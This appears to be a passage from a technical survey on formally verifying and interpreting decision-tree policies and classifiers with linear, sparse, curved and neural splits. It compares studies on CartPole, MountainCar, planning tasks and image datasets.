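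König and colleagues began by showing that good test scores are poor evidence of safety. They took six tree policies for CartPole, the standard version of the cart-and-pole task, all with nearly perfect average scores. The score rewards every step on which the pole stays up, yet the verifier could not prove any of the six safe for 200 steps, and it could prove one safe for only 27. For another policy, they found real failures from 12 of 100 million random starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including one of those states.

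On CartPole, retraining raised the average number of steps with a safety proof from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The same procedure with ordinary starting states reached 85.2, and it needed ten rounds to get as far as VESPA did in two. No run produced a proof for all 200 steps, but the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs, so the true number of safe steps may be higher. After retraining, the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. König and colleagues suspect the score fell because the retraining episodes stopped at step 200, while the score counts 500 steps.

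The results were better on MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley to climb a hill. None of the 12 original trees provably reached the top within 200 steps from every starting position. After at most five rounds of retraining with counterexamples, 53 of 60 runs ended with a tree that did, compared with 46 of 60 when retraining used ordinary starting states. The counterexamples therefore helped, but most of the improvement came from repeated training and checking. Here the average score also rose, from 84 to 92.

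On CartPole the sets were boxes, which axis-aligned tests cut exactly. On MountainCar they were zonotopes, symmetric shapes such as parallelograms. A zonotope can represent the slanted set from the cart example exactly, but cutting that parallelogram at x = 0 leaves two triangles. Triangles are not zonotopes, so the program has to enclose each one in a larger shape. The 53 proofs therefore did not depend on exact cuts. False alarms were still rare, since 98.6% of the starting regions without a proof contained a real failure.

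### Tree ensembles against their neural teachers

An ensemble of trees is harder to verify than one tree, both for single predictions and for safety over time. In 2024, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues tested whether ensembles are still easier to verify than neural networks (*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*). They trained random forests and boosted trees to imitate networks on planning tasks, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and sorting aircraft parts, and on steering a small robot around obstacles.

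The method groups states by which of a list of true-or-false conditions they satisfy. For every pair of groups, a solver determines whether the policy can lead from some state in one group to some state in the other. If no chain of groups leads from a start state to an unsafe state, the policy is safe. If one does, the method checks whether the chain corresponds to a real sequence of states, and adds conditions to split the groups if it doesn't.

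With one exception, the ensembles were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify than their neural teachers. In several cases the solver proved an ensemble safe, sometimes within seconds, but had not finished checking its teacher after 12 hours. On most tasks the ensembles chose almost the same actions as their teachers and earned about the same reward. The aircraft-parts task was the only one where a good ensemble was sometimes difficult to learn.

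This is probably the best evidence that a controller can be verifiable without performing worse, though it compares solvers as well as models. The tree ensembles were checked with Veritas, a program built for them, and the teacher networks with Marabou, which is built for networks. With general-purpose solvers, checking the ensembles was at least ten times slower on all but the smallest problems. Jain and colleagues also discarded policies that had failed in simulation, which made the remaining ones more likely to be safe. In the robot task, trees that imitated an unsafe network were safe by luck, turning away at the last moment from a wall that the network drove into.

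In *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (2026), Schubert and Höller sped up the checks on the planning tasks further. They store whole sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of yes/no questions about the bits of the state. The search moves forward one step at a time from all the starting states. Their best variant works out the ensemble's decisions only for the states it has just reached, because doing so for all states in advance often took far longer than the search. The table compares its time in seconds with that of Jain and colleagues' method.

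| Task and policy | Trees | Predicate abstraction | Symbolic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld 4, boosted trees | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Blocksworld 6, random forest | 10 | 2,118 | 12 |
| Blocksworld 6, boosted trees | 20 | 3,153 | 138 |
| Blocksworld 8, boosted trees | 30 | 12,140 | 1,459 |
| Transport, boosted trees (unsafe) | 10 | 1,075 | 2 |

The gain is large on the harder tasks, but this variant settles only one more policy than predicate abstraction, 27 of 30 compared with 26. The proofs cover runs of any length because each variable in these tasks is a whole number within a fixed range, so the number of states is finite and the search must eventually stop finding new ones. The search is not guaranteed to end when a variable is continuous, such as the position of a cart.

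### What richer splits do to a box

All these proofs concern axis-aligned tests. The table shows what changes with richer tests by comparing how three tests divide the cart's starting box, which has positions from −1 to 1, velocities from 0 to 1 and an area of 2. The last column gives the total area of the smallest boxes that enclose the states on each branch.

| Test | Exact pieces | Total area of enclosing boxes |
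|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0 | two boxes | 2 |
| x + v ≥ 0 | a triangle and a quadrilateral | 3 |
| relu(x) + relu(−x) + relu(v) − 1 ≥ 0 | one triangle that fails, two that pass | 4 |

The linear test is sensible for a cart because it accounts for where the cart is heading. But the smallest box around the quadrilateral is the entire starting box, so a program that stores only boxes would apply that action to every state in it. With the neural test, this happens on both branches, so the program would follow each action from the whole box, and the split would not narrow the states for either one.

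One way to avoid this loss is to cut the box into smaller boxes until most of them each lie entirely on one side of the boundary, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of features. Another is to store polyhedra instead of boxes. A linear split cuts a polyhedron into two and adds one inequality to each. If the dynamics are also linear, the next set is again a polyhedron, so the calculation stays exact. However, the inequalities accumulate, and a path of ten tests repeated over 200 steps can add as many as 2,000.

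A program that uses polyhedra handles linear splits as easily as axis-aligned ones. The same should be largely true of zonotopes, which lose accuracy at either kind of split. Axis-aligned splits therefore have a special advantage only with boxes, the kind of set that takes the least computation. This also matters for existing software. Veritas accepts only boxes, so Jain and colleagues had to express each linear constraint in their planning tasks as extra trees, whose number grows exponentially with the number of variables in the constraint. Linear splits in the policy would cause the same problem.

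A linear split can also save work by replacing many axis-aligned splits. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a square grid with exits on the left and right, where the best policy is to go left below the diagonal and right above it. On a ten-by-ten grid, the tree from VIPER needs 21 nodes, including 11 leaves. A model with one linear test needs three nodes on a grid of any size. If the reachable set covers the whole grid, the first tree cuts it into 11 boxes and the second into two pieces with slanted edges. After five steps, there could be up to 161,051 pieces with the first tree and 32 with the second. Handling fewer but more complicated pieces may well take less computation overall, although Vasic and colleagues did not measure this.

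MoËT, a design by Vasic and colleagues, puts a linear gate above several axis-aligned trees. The gate scores each tree with a weighted sum of the features, and in the hard version, the policy uses the tree with the highest score. With two trees, the gate is exactly one linear split at the root. With more, each tree applies to a convex polyhedron of inputs, so a program can still write the policy as linear inequalities and pass it to a solver. Vasic and colleagues did this for CartPole. According to König and colleagues, the proof covers ten steps, as VIPER's does.

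Vasic and colleagues argue that translating neural networks directly does not scale because it requires nonlinear arithmetic. The objection is fair for networks with smooth units, but ReLU networks need only linear arithmetic. They are difficult because of the number of cases to check.

Interpretable Continuous Control Trees, which Paleja and colleagues introduced in 2022 for tasks such as driving, use axis-aligned splits, which test one feature at each node. Each leaf holds a linear function of a few features, so the steering angle can vary smoothly within a leaf region. Paleja and colleagues state that such trees can be verified in linear time. This is reasonable for a question about one decision, where a program visits each leaf once, but it cannot hold in general for safety over many steps. That problem is already PSPACE-complete for trees with constant leaves, which are a special case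 of this design.

### Converting a neural controller into linear splits

A neural split can produce far more pieces than a linear one. In a node with four features and one layer of eight hidden units, the units can divide the states into at most 163 regions with different activation patterns, and the sign of the output can cut each region in two. One box can therefore become 326 pieces in one step, compared with two for a linear split. Over ten steps, the upper limits are about 10^25 pieces for neural splits and 1,024 for linear splits. A small box will cross only a few of the boundaries, so the actual counts should be far lower, but the program still has to check which pieces are empty.

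In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) convert a ReLU controller into an equivalent tree of linear splits once, before verification starts. They use the unit-by-unit conversion described earlier and solve linear programs during construction to leave out branches that no state can reach. They call the result a soft decision tree, but it is a hard tree because each state follows only one path.

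For a fixed number of features and layers, the size of the tree grows only polynomially with the width of the layers, but the exponent is large. The upper bound is 106,276 nodes for a controller with four features, two hidden layers of eight units and two actions, and about 25 million if both layers are doubled to 16 units. The trees in the paper's experiments were small enough that each conversion took less than a minute.

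The converted tree simplifies each step for the solver because its formula contains only tests on the state. A formula for the network needs an extra variable, and a choice between "on" and "off", for every hidden unit at every step. A network with two hidden layers of 32 units each requires 12,800 such choices over 200 steps.

Chang and colleagues first tried to check all steps with one formula, as Bastani and colleagues had done. Even for a MountainCar network with a single hidden unit, the solver exceeded its 60,000-second limit on horizons longer than 38 steps. With the equivalent three-leaf tree, the solver could handle 64 steps. On CartPole, the method failed beyond ten steps for every controller.

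They then checked one or two steps at a time and enclosed the reachable states in a box after each round, which let them cover 200 steps of MountainCar and 25 of CartPole. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times as fast as verifying the network on MountainCar and up to twice as fast on CartPole, and the advantage grew with the number of layers. The number of features may explain part of the difference between the tasks, since MountainCar has two and CartPole has four, and the converted trees grew faster for CartPole.

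These speed-ups are relative to the researchers' own solver. They left a comparison with the best network verifiers for future work. Those verifiers have improved a great deal since 2023, so the advantage could now be smaller. The proofs also covered only a narrow range of starting states, with the car at rest in an interval 0.01 wide.

Exact conversion has an advantage over distillation because the tree and the network choose the same action in every state. A proof for the tree therefore also holds for the network, apart from rounding errors, so an engineer can verify the tree and still deploy the network.

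None of these studies verifies a tree of neural splits directly, but the CartPole networks of Chang and colleagues come close. Each network has one output per action and chooses the action with the larger output. Since there are only two actions, the choice depends on the sign of the difference between the outputs, so the controller is in effect the smallest possible neural tree, with one neural split and two constant leaves. Converting this split into linear splits before checking it was up to twice as fast as checking it directly. A tree with several neural nodes would have more units to convert, but a set of states that reaches only some of the nodes would involve only the units in those nodes. Whether that would make up for the additional linear pieces is an open question.

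### Do smooth controllers have an advantage?

Schilling and colleagues point out a disadvantage of trees compared with networks, which is that a tree can give very different actions to two states on either side of a threshold. Many neural controllers output a number, such as a steering angle, that changes gradually with the state, so similar states receive similar actions and tend to stay together.

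In the cart example, the two-leaf tree split the starting box into one group of states with velocities from 1 to 2 and another with velocities from −1 to 0. If the action were −x instead, the box would become a parallelogram and stay one after any number of steps. A single zonotope would represent the reachable states exactly for this kind of controller, while the tree needs more and more boxes.

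Real networks are not linear, though, so a verifier has to enclose their outputs in approximate bounds, and the approximation errors add up over time. This is why Ivanov and colleagues had to divide the quadrotor's starting set into 16 parts, while the tree's verification handled the whole set at once. In that case, the network's approximation errors made verification harder than the cuts at the tree's boundaries did. This could change for a tree whose boundaries the system crosses at almost every step.

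The argument also offers little support for neural splits. A split uses only the sign of the network's output, so the action jumps at the boundary, however smooth the network is. Chang and colleagues note that such jumps make networks with a few discrete actions especially hard to verify, because a small error in the calculated set can add an entirely different action. A neural split therefore combines the sudden jumps of a tree with the many pieces of a network. A network in a leaf would benefit more from smoothness, since its output could vary gradually across the leaf region and jump only at the borders with other leaves.

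## Designs between a linear split and a neural split

Several designs are intended to gain some of a neural split's extra accuracy while keeping the tree readable and easy to verify. Some limit how many features a node can combine, so a person can read its weights or draw its boundary. Others keep the decision nodes linear and put a network in front of the tree or in its leaves.

### Linear splits with few features

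A linear split on 50 features can have 50 nonzero weights, which is too many for most people to use. On benchmark datasets, *Correlation and Unintended Biases on Univariate and Multivariate Decision Trees* (2023) found that linear trees kept a large share of their weights on average, which may cancel the benefit of having fewer nodes to read. The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the error that each node minimizes:

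error + λ × (|w1| + |w2| + … + |wn|)

TAO can include an L1 penalty with strength λ whenever it updates a node. The penalty keeps a feature out of the node's test unless giving it a little weight would reduce the error by more than λ per unit of weight, so a larger λ sets more weights to exactly zero. If all of a node's weights are zero, the node sends every input down the same branch, and the training method can delete it.

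Sparse linear splits are already used in practice, as part of the top-ranked configuration of Yggdrasil Decision Forests, Google's library for training tree ensembles, according to *Vectorized Dynamic Histograms for Sparse Oblique Forests* (Lubonja, Wan and colleagues, 2026). With the paper's faster code, random forests with sparse linear splits take about as long to train as axis-aligned ones. A person may understand one sparse node but not hundreds of trees at once, so forests have little interpretability, though the paper says that these splits preserve it. Ensembles are also hard to verify, even with axis-aligned splits.

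In a single tree with continuous features, sparse splits still need only one linear program per leaf. Sparsity doesn't make yes/no features easier to handle, because the 3-SAT tree described earlier uses only three features per split.

### Splits on two features

A split on two features has a boundary that fits on a scatter plot. Doctors, for example, use the ratio of waist to height as a warning sign for heart disease, with a limit of 0.5. This rule is the linear split

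waist − 0.5 × height ≥ 0

A person who is 180 cm tall and has a waist of 95 cm scores 5 and passes.

Good two-feature splits are also much easier to find. For 1,000 examples with ten features, an exhaustive search checks about 90 million candidate splits on two features, compared with 3 × 10^26 on all ten. *Bivariate Decision Trees* (Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, 2024) presents a faster method called BiCART. It computes weighted sums of each pair of features, using a fixed set of weight pairs, and CART then looks for the best threshold on any of these sums.

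Splits that each test only two features keep verification easy even when every feature is yes/no. Any test of two such features can be written as a few conditions like "A is true or B is false". Finding values that satisfy all of these conditions is the 2-SAT problem, which computers can solve quickly, unlike 3-SAT.

The gain in accuracy depends on how often the boundary between classes is slanted. In tests on pairs of features from benchmark datasets, *Correlation and Unintended Biases on Univariate and Multivariate Decision Trees* found that splits on both features beat splits on one by at least 2% in fewer than 16% of the pairs, mainly where the two features were correlated. A few useful pairs may still be enough to improve a tree, because the training algorithm can select them from all the available pairs, and a dataset with ten features has 45.

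BiCART was probably one to two percentage points more accurate than CART in the experiments in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2025). The reported averages are 89.6% for BiCART and 85.2% for CART, but BiCART's covers only 23 of the 26 datasets because it ran out of memory on the other three. CART scored just 71.5% and 55.2% on two of those, and its average without the three would be about 88%. Memory also limited BiCART to at most eight directions per pair, whereas its inventors had used 30 to 90, so it might do better on a machine with more memory.

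### Curves on one feature

Some relationships bend instead of slanting. A doctor may worry about a body temperature below 36 °C or above 38 °C, and an axis-aligned tree needs two nodes to test for both. Upadhya and Cohen do it in one, with the test

f(xj) ≤ 0

where xj is a single feature and f is a learned curve, or "shape function". For the temperature rule, f could be 1 − |x − 37|, which is zero or negative at 36 and below and at 38 and above.

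Their training method, ShapeCART, learns a step function instead of a smooth curve. At each node, it does the following for every feature:

1. Grow a small CART tree on that feature alone, which divides its range into at most 64 intervals.
2. Assign each interval to the left or right branch.
3. Change one assignment at a time for as long as this makes the two groups of examples purer.

The node then uses the feature that gives the purest split. On the training data, this split is at least as pure as CART's best threshold at the same node, because ShapeCART considers that threshold as a starting point.

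A person sees a plot for each node, with the feature on the horizontal axis and one color per branch. Upadhya and Cohen give an example from a dataset of people's eye movements as they read titles. The tree predicts that a title is relevant because the time spent on backward eye movements is below 220, the last jump of the eye is shorter than 5, and the title has four or five words. This explanation is about as easy to follow as a path through an axis-aligned tree. A whole node is harder to understand if its plot has dozens of intervals, and nobody has yet tested how well people read these plots.

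The table shows average accuracy over the 26 datasets, for trees with a depth of at most six.

| Split | Greedy training (%) | Refined with TAO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 85.2 | 85.4 |
| Curve, two branches | 86.3 | 86.8 |
| Curve, three branches | 87.8 | 88.0 |

Within each column, the first two rows differ mainly in the split, so the curve adds a little over one point. A third branch adds at least that much more, but a tree of depth six can then have 729 leaves instead of 64. DPDT, a newer method that trains ordinary thresholds without greedy search, reached 86.2%, almost as high as the greedily trained curves.

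The gains are also uneven. On Avila, where the task is to identify which of 12 copyists wrote part of a medieval Bible, the two-branch curve raised accuracy from 65.2% to 82.0%. That dataset accounts for more than half of the average gain from greedy training. On a dataset of dry beans, CART was slightly more accurate.

Counting nodes makes these trees look simpler than they are. Upadhya and Cohen use a pattern of stripes along one feature to prove that one curve can replace any number of thresholds. With 20 boundaries between stripes, an axis-aligned tree needs 20 nodes and a tree with curves needs one. But ShapeCART would have to store 21 intervals in that node, so it has moved the complexity rather than reduced it. A person would still probably spot the stripes more easily in one plot than in 20 separate tests.

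Proofs about single predictions remain almost as easy as with thresholds. Suppose a path tests six different features, and each test accepts 32 separate intervals. The leaf region then consists of about a billion boxes, but each test restricts only one feature, so a verifier can check the features one by one with at most 192 range comparisons. To find the nearest counterfactual, it moves each feature to the closest interval that the path accepts. Neural splits become hard to verify only when they combine features. If f were a small ReLU network, the same approach would still work, since a program can find every point where a function of one number changes sign.

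But this advantage largely disappears for a controller. Reachability analysis has to follow the states in each box to the next step, so one leaf could produce up to a billion pieces in one step.

One-feature curves cannot represent a slanted boundary exactly, so Upadhya and Cohen also tried curves on two features, which a person can view as a colored map. On the 23 datasets, trees with two-feature curves averaged 91.4%, compared with 89.6% for BiCART. On two datasets, these trees did about as well at depth two as two-feature linear trees did at depth six.

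Verifying trees that split on two-feature curves is NP-complete, even with continuous features. Deciding whether a map can be colored with three colors so that no two neighboring countries share a color is also NP-complete. Each country can have a feature between 0 and 3, with the ranges 0–1, 1–2 and 2–3 standing for the three colors. A two-feature curve can then test whether two neighbors have different colors. In a chain with one such test per border, an input can pass every test only if the map has a valid coloring.

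### Linear splits on learned features

None of these splits is much use on raw pixels, because a single pixel, or a pair of them, means so little. A tree for images can instead apply linear splits to features from a trained network. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2021), in *NBDT*, build such a tree, the Neural-Backed Decision Tree mentioned earlier, out of the network's own last layer. That layer normally has one weight vector per class and picks the class whose vector gives the largest weighted sum of the features. The tree replaces it as follows:

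1. Group the classes with the most similar weight vectors, then merge the most similar groups until all the classes form one tree.
2. Give each node the average of the weight vectors of the classes below it.
3. At each branching point, compute the weighted sums for the two child nodes and convert them into two shares that add up to 1.
4. Multiply the shares along each path, and choose the leaf with the largest product.

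The shares depend only on the difference between the two sums, so each node is a soft linear split. Wan and colleagues also retrain the network with a loss that penalizes errors in the tree's output. The tree's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, was 77.1% with this loss and 61.9% without it.

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the tree reached 76.6% and the original network 77.2%. The next table separates the effect of the tree from the effect of the retraining. The one-path figures come from an appendix to the *NBDT* preprint (2020).

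| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | TinyImageNet, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 75.9 | 67.7 |
| Retrained network, ordinary last layer | 77.0 | 68.5 |
| Tree, all paths | 77.1 | 67.7 |
| Tree, one path | 74.3 | 64.4 |

The tree is more accurate than the original network on CIFAR-100, but the retrained network does equally well without the tree, so the improvement comes from the retraining. The headline accuracy is for the soft version of the tree, where the path shown to the user can include a node that assigned a higher probability to the other branch. Following a single path instead lowers accuracy by about three points.

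Each explanation is a chain of labels such as "animal, mammal, cat". The labels come from WordNet, a hierarchy of nouns, and name the narrowest concept that covers every class below a node. They describe the classes, so they are a guess at what the node tests. Wan and colleagues checked the labels on images from classes that the network had never seen. The animal-or-vehicle node sorted 74.8% of these images correctly, compared with 66.1% when they took the class chosen by the original network and sorted the image by whether that class was an animal or a vehicle.

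They also tested the explanations on people. In one survey, participants had to find the misclassified image among three. When shown the tree's decisions but not its final answer, they succeeded in 237 of 600 attempts, compared with 87 when shown saliency maps. Wan and colleagues call this an almost threefold improvement. But random guessing would give about 200 correct answers, so the tree helped only a little, and the saliency maps seem to have misled people.

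In another survey, people classified badly blurred images with help from both models, which always disagreed. Their accuracy rose from 27.2% to 42.5%. Each model was right in 30% of cases, but people sided with the tree in 52% of their answers and with the ordinary network in 28%. Always following one model would have given only 30% accuracy, so people did use some judgment, but they trusted the tree more than its accuracy justified. When people chose which explanation to trust for the same prediction, 65.9% of those with a preference chose the tree, and the share rose to 73.5% when the prediction was wrong. Wan and colleagues count this as a success, but an explanation that makes people more confident in wrong answers could do harm.

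### Which neurons the tree uses

Sparse splits can show which of a network's features matter for each decision. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov, 2022) replaced the final layers of a VGG-16 network, trained on 16 ImageNet classes, with a hard tree trained with TAO. The tree receives 8,192 features. The original network's test error was 6.79%.

| Penalty λ | Nodes, including leaves | Features used | Test error (%) |
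|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51 | 4,423 | 7.62 |
| 1 | 39 | 1,366 | 7.90 |
| 33 | 31 | 408 | 9.56 |

Reducing the number of features by two thirds lowered performance by only 0.28 points. The smallest tree has one leaf per class, and its structure suggests what the network has learned. In a shorter version of the paper, Hada and colleagues (2024) note that the classes seem to be grouped by background. Warplanes, airliners, school buses, fire engines and sports cars share one branch, while ships share another with killer whales and coral reefs. Goldfish, which appear in bowls in the training images, are separate from both groups. Hada and colleagues suspect that the network might therefore misclassify a bald eagle standing on a road. The tree is useful even as a source of hypotheses, since a person could test this one with a few photographs.

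Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán applied the same idea to LeNet-5 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. In ordinary TAO, nodes near the root keep the most weights because more examples reach them, so their total error is larger and a fixed penalty has less effect. To spread the weights more evenly, the researchers scaled each node's penalty by a power of the number of examples that reach it. Their best tree had 12 leaves and 1,298 nonzero parameters, compared with 59,134 in the layers it replaced. Its test error was 11.7%, about one percentage point higher than the network's.

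Linear splits were essential for this result. On the same features, the best axis-aligned tree from CART had 5,567 nodes and an error of 23.4%. Training axis-aligned splits with TAO lowered the error only to 21.8%, with 4,400 nodes.

Some decisions depend on few neurons. The node that separates sneakers from bags uses 32 of the 400 features, while the one that separates coats from shirts uses 193. Each feature depends on one patch of the image, so the researchers could map where a node gets its information. The sneaker-or-bag node relies mostly on the upper left, where a bag has a corner and a shoe usually leaves a gap. When the researchers drew the missing corner onto an oddly shaped bag that the network had mistaken for a sneaker, both the network and the tree classified the edited picture correctly. This is better evidence than the map alone, but it is a single example.

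A person can follow the logic of these trees but cannot tell what the inputs mean. The weights show that feature 212 counts against "bag", but not what feature 212 measures. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán acknowledge that the precise meaning of such a feature is difficult to understand. The tree also only approximates the layers it replaces, so its explanations are guaranteed to be faithful only if the tree itself makes the predictions.

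### Proofs about pixels

One linear program per leaf can answer questions about the tree's inputs, which are features computed by the network. But people usually want to know whether a small change to the pixels can change the class, and answering that requires analyzing the network as well.

A linear program that includes only the limits on each feature can raise a false alarm because, like simple bound propagation, it leaves out how the features depend on each other. For example, if a pixel x lies between −1 and 1, the program allows the features relu(x) and relu(−x) to both equal 1, although they are never positive together.

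If the linear program finds no counterexample, however, the property holds for every image in the set, as long as the feature limits from bound propagation are valid. An exact answer requires searching the network's activation patterns, which is again NP-complete.

Sharing one network among the nodes can leave fewer hidden units to search than giving each node its own. With eight hidden units per node, a path through three neural nodes has 24 units to search. If the nodes share one eight-unit network, the path has only eight, and each node adds one inequality. In practice, though, a shared image network such as VGG-16 is far larger than a typical network at a single node.

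### Linear nodes with networks in the leaves

Trees with linear nodes and neural-network leaves matched trees with neural nodes on MNIST. Their linear splits keep an input's route to a leaf readable and verifiable, but the network at the leaf is a black box, and verifying it is NP-complete. On photographs, even the route can be hard to interpret, because each linear split has a weight for every pixel.

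Knowing the route can make the rest of the proof much easier. If a set of inputs can reach only one of four leaves, a verifier can ignore the other three networks. The inequalities on the path also reduce the set of inputs it has to check for the remaining network.

Some leaves can also do without a network. A car's controller could start with the linear test

distance − 2 × speed ≤ 0

which passes when an obstacle is at most two seconds away, and send those states to a leaf that always brakes. An engineer could then prove that the car brakes in all such states, however complicated the networks in the other leaves are. This would not prove that the car never crashes, which also depends on its dynamics. MoËT goes further and uses no networks at all below its linear gate.

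### The designs compared

The last column gives the work needed to decide whether any input in a box can change the output. The entries are for a hard tree with continuous features and, except where noted, constant leaves.

| Design | Accuracy | What a person can see | Checking a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear split on all features | often far above CART if well trained | every weight, often too many to use | one linear program per leaf |
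| Sparse linear split | slightly lower with a moderate penalty | a shorter list of weights | one linear program per leaf |
| Linear split on two features | probably 1–2 points above CART | a line on a scatter plot | one linear program per leaf |
| Curve on one feature | just over 1 point above a threshold | a colored plot | range comparisons |
| Curve on two features | about 2 points above a two-feature line | a colored map | NP-complete |
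| Linear split on learned features | about 1–3 points below the full network | the logic, but not the meaning of the features | NP-complete for changes to pixels |
| Linear nodes, network leaves | equal to neural nodes on MNIST | the route, but not the final step | linear programs for the route, NP-complete for the output |
| Neural split | gain over well-trained linear splits unknown | which inputs go each way, but not why | NP-complete |
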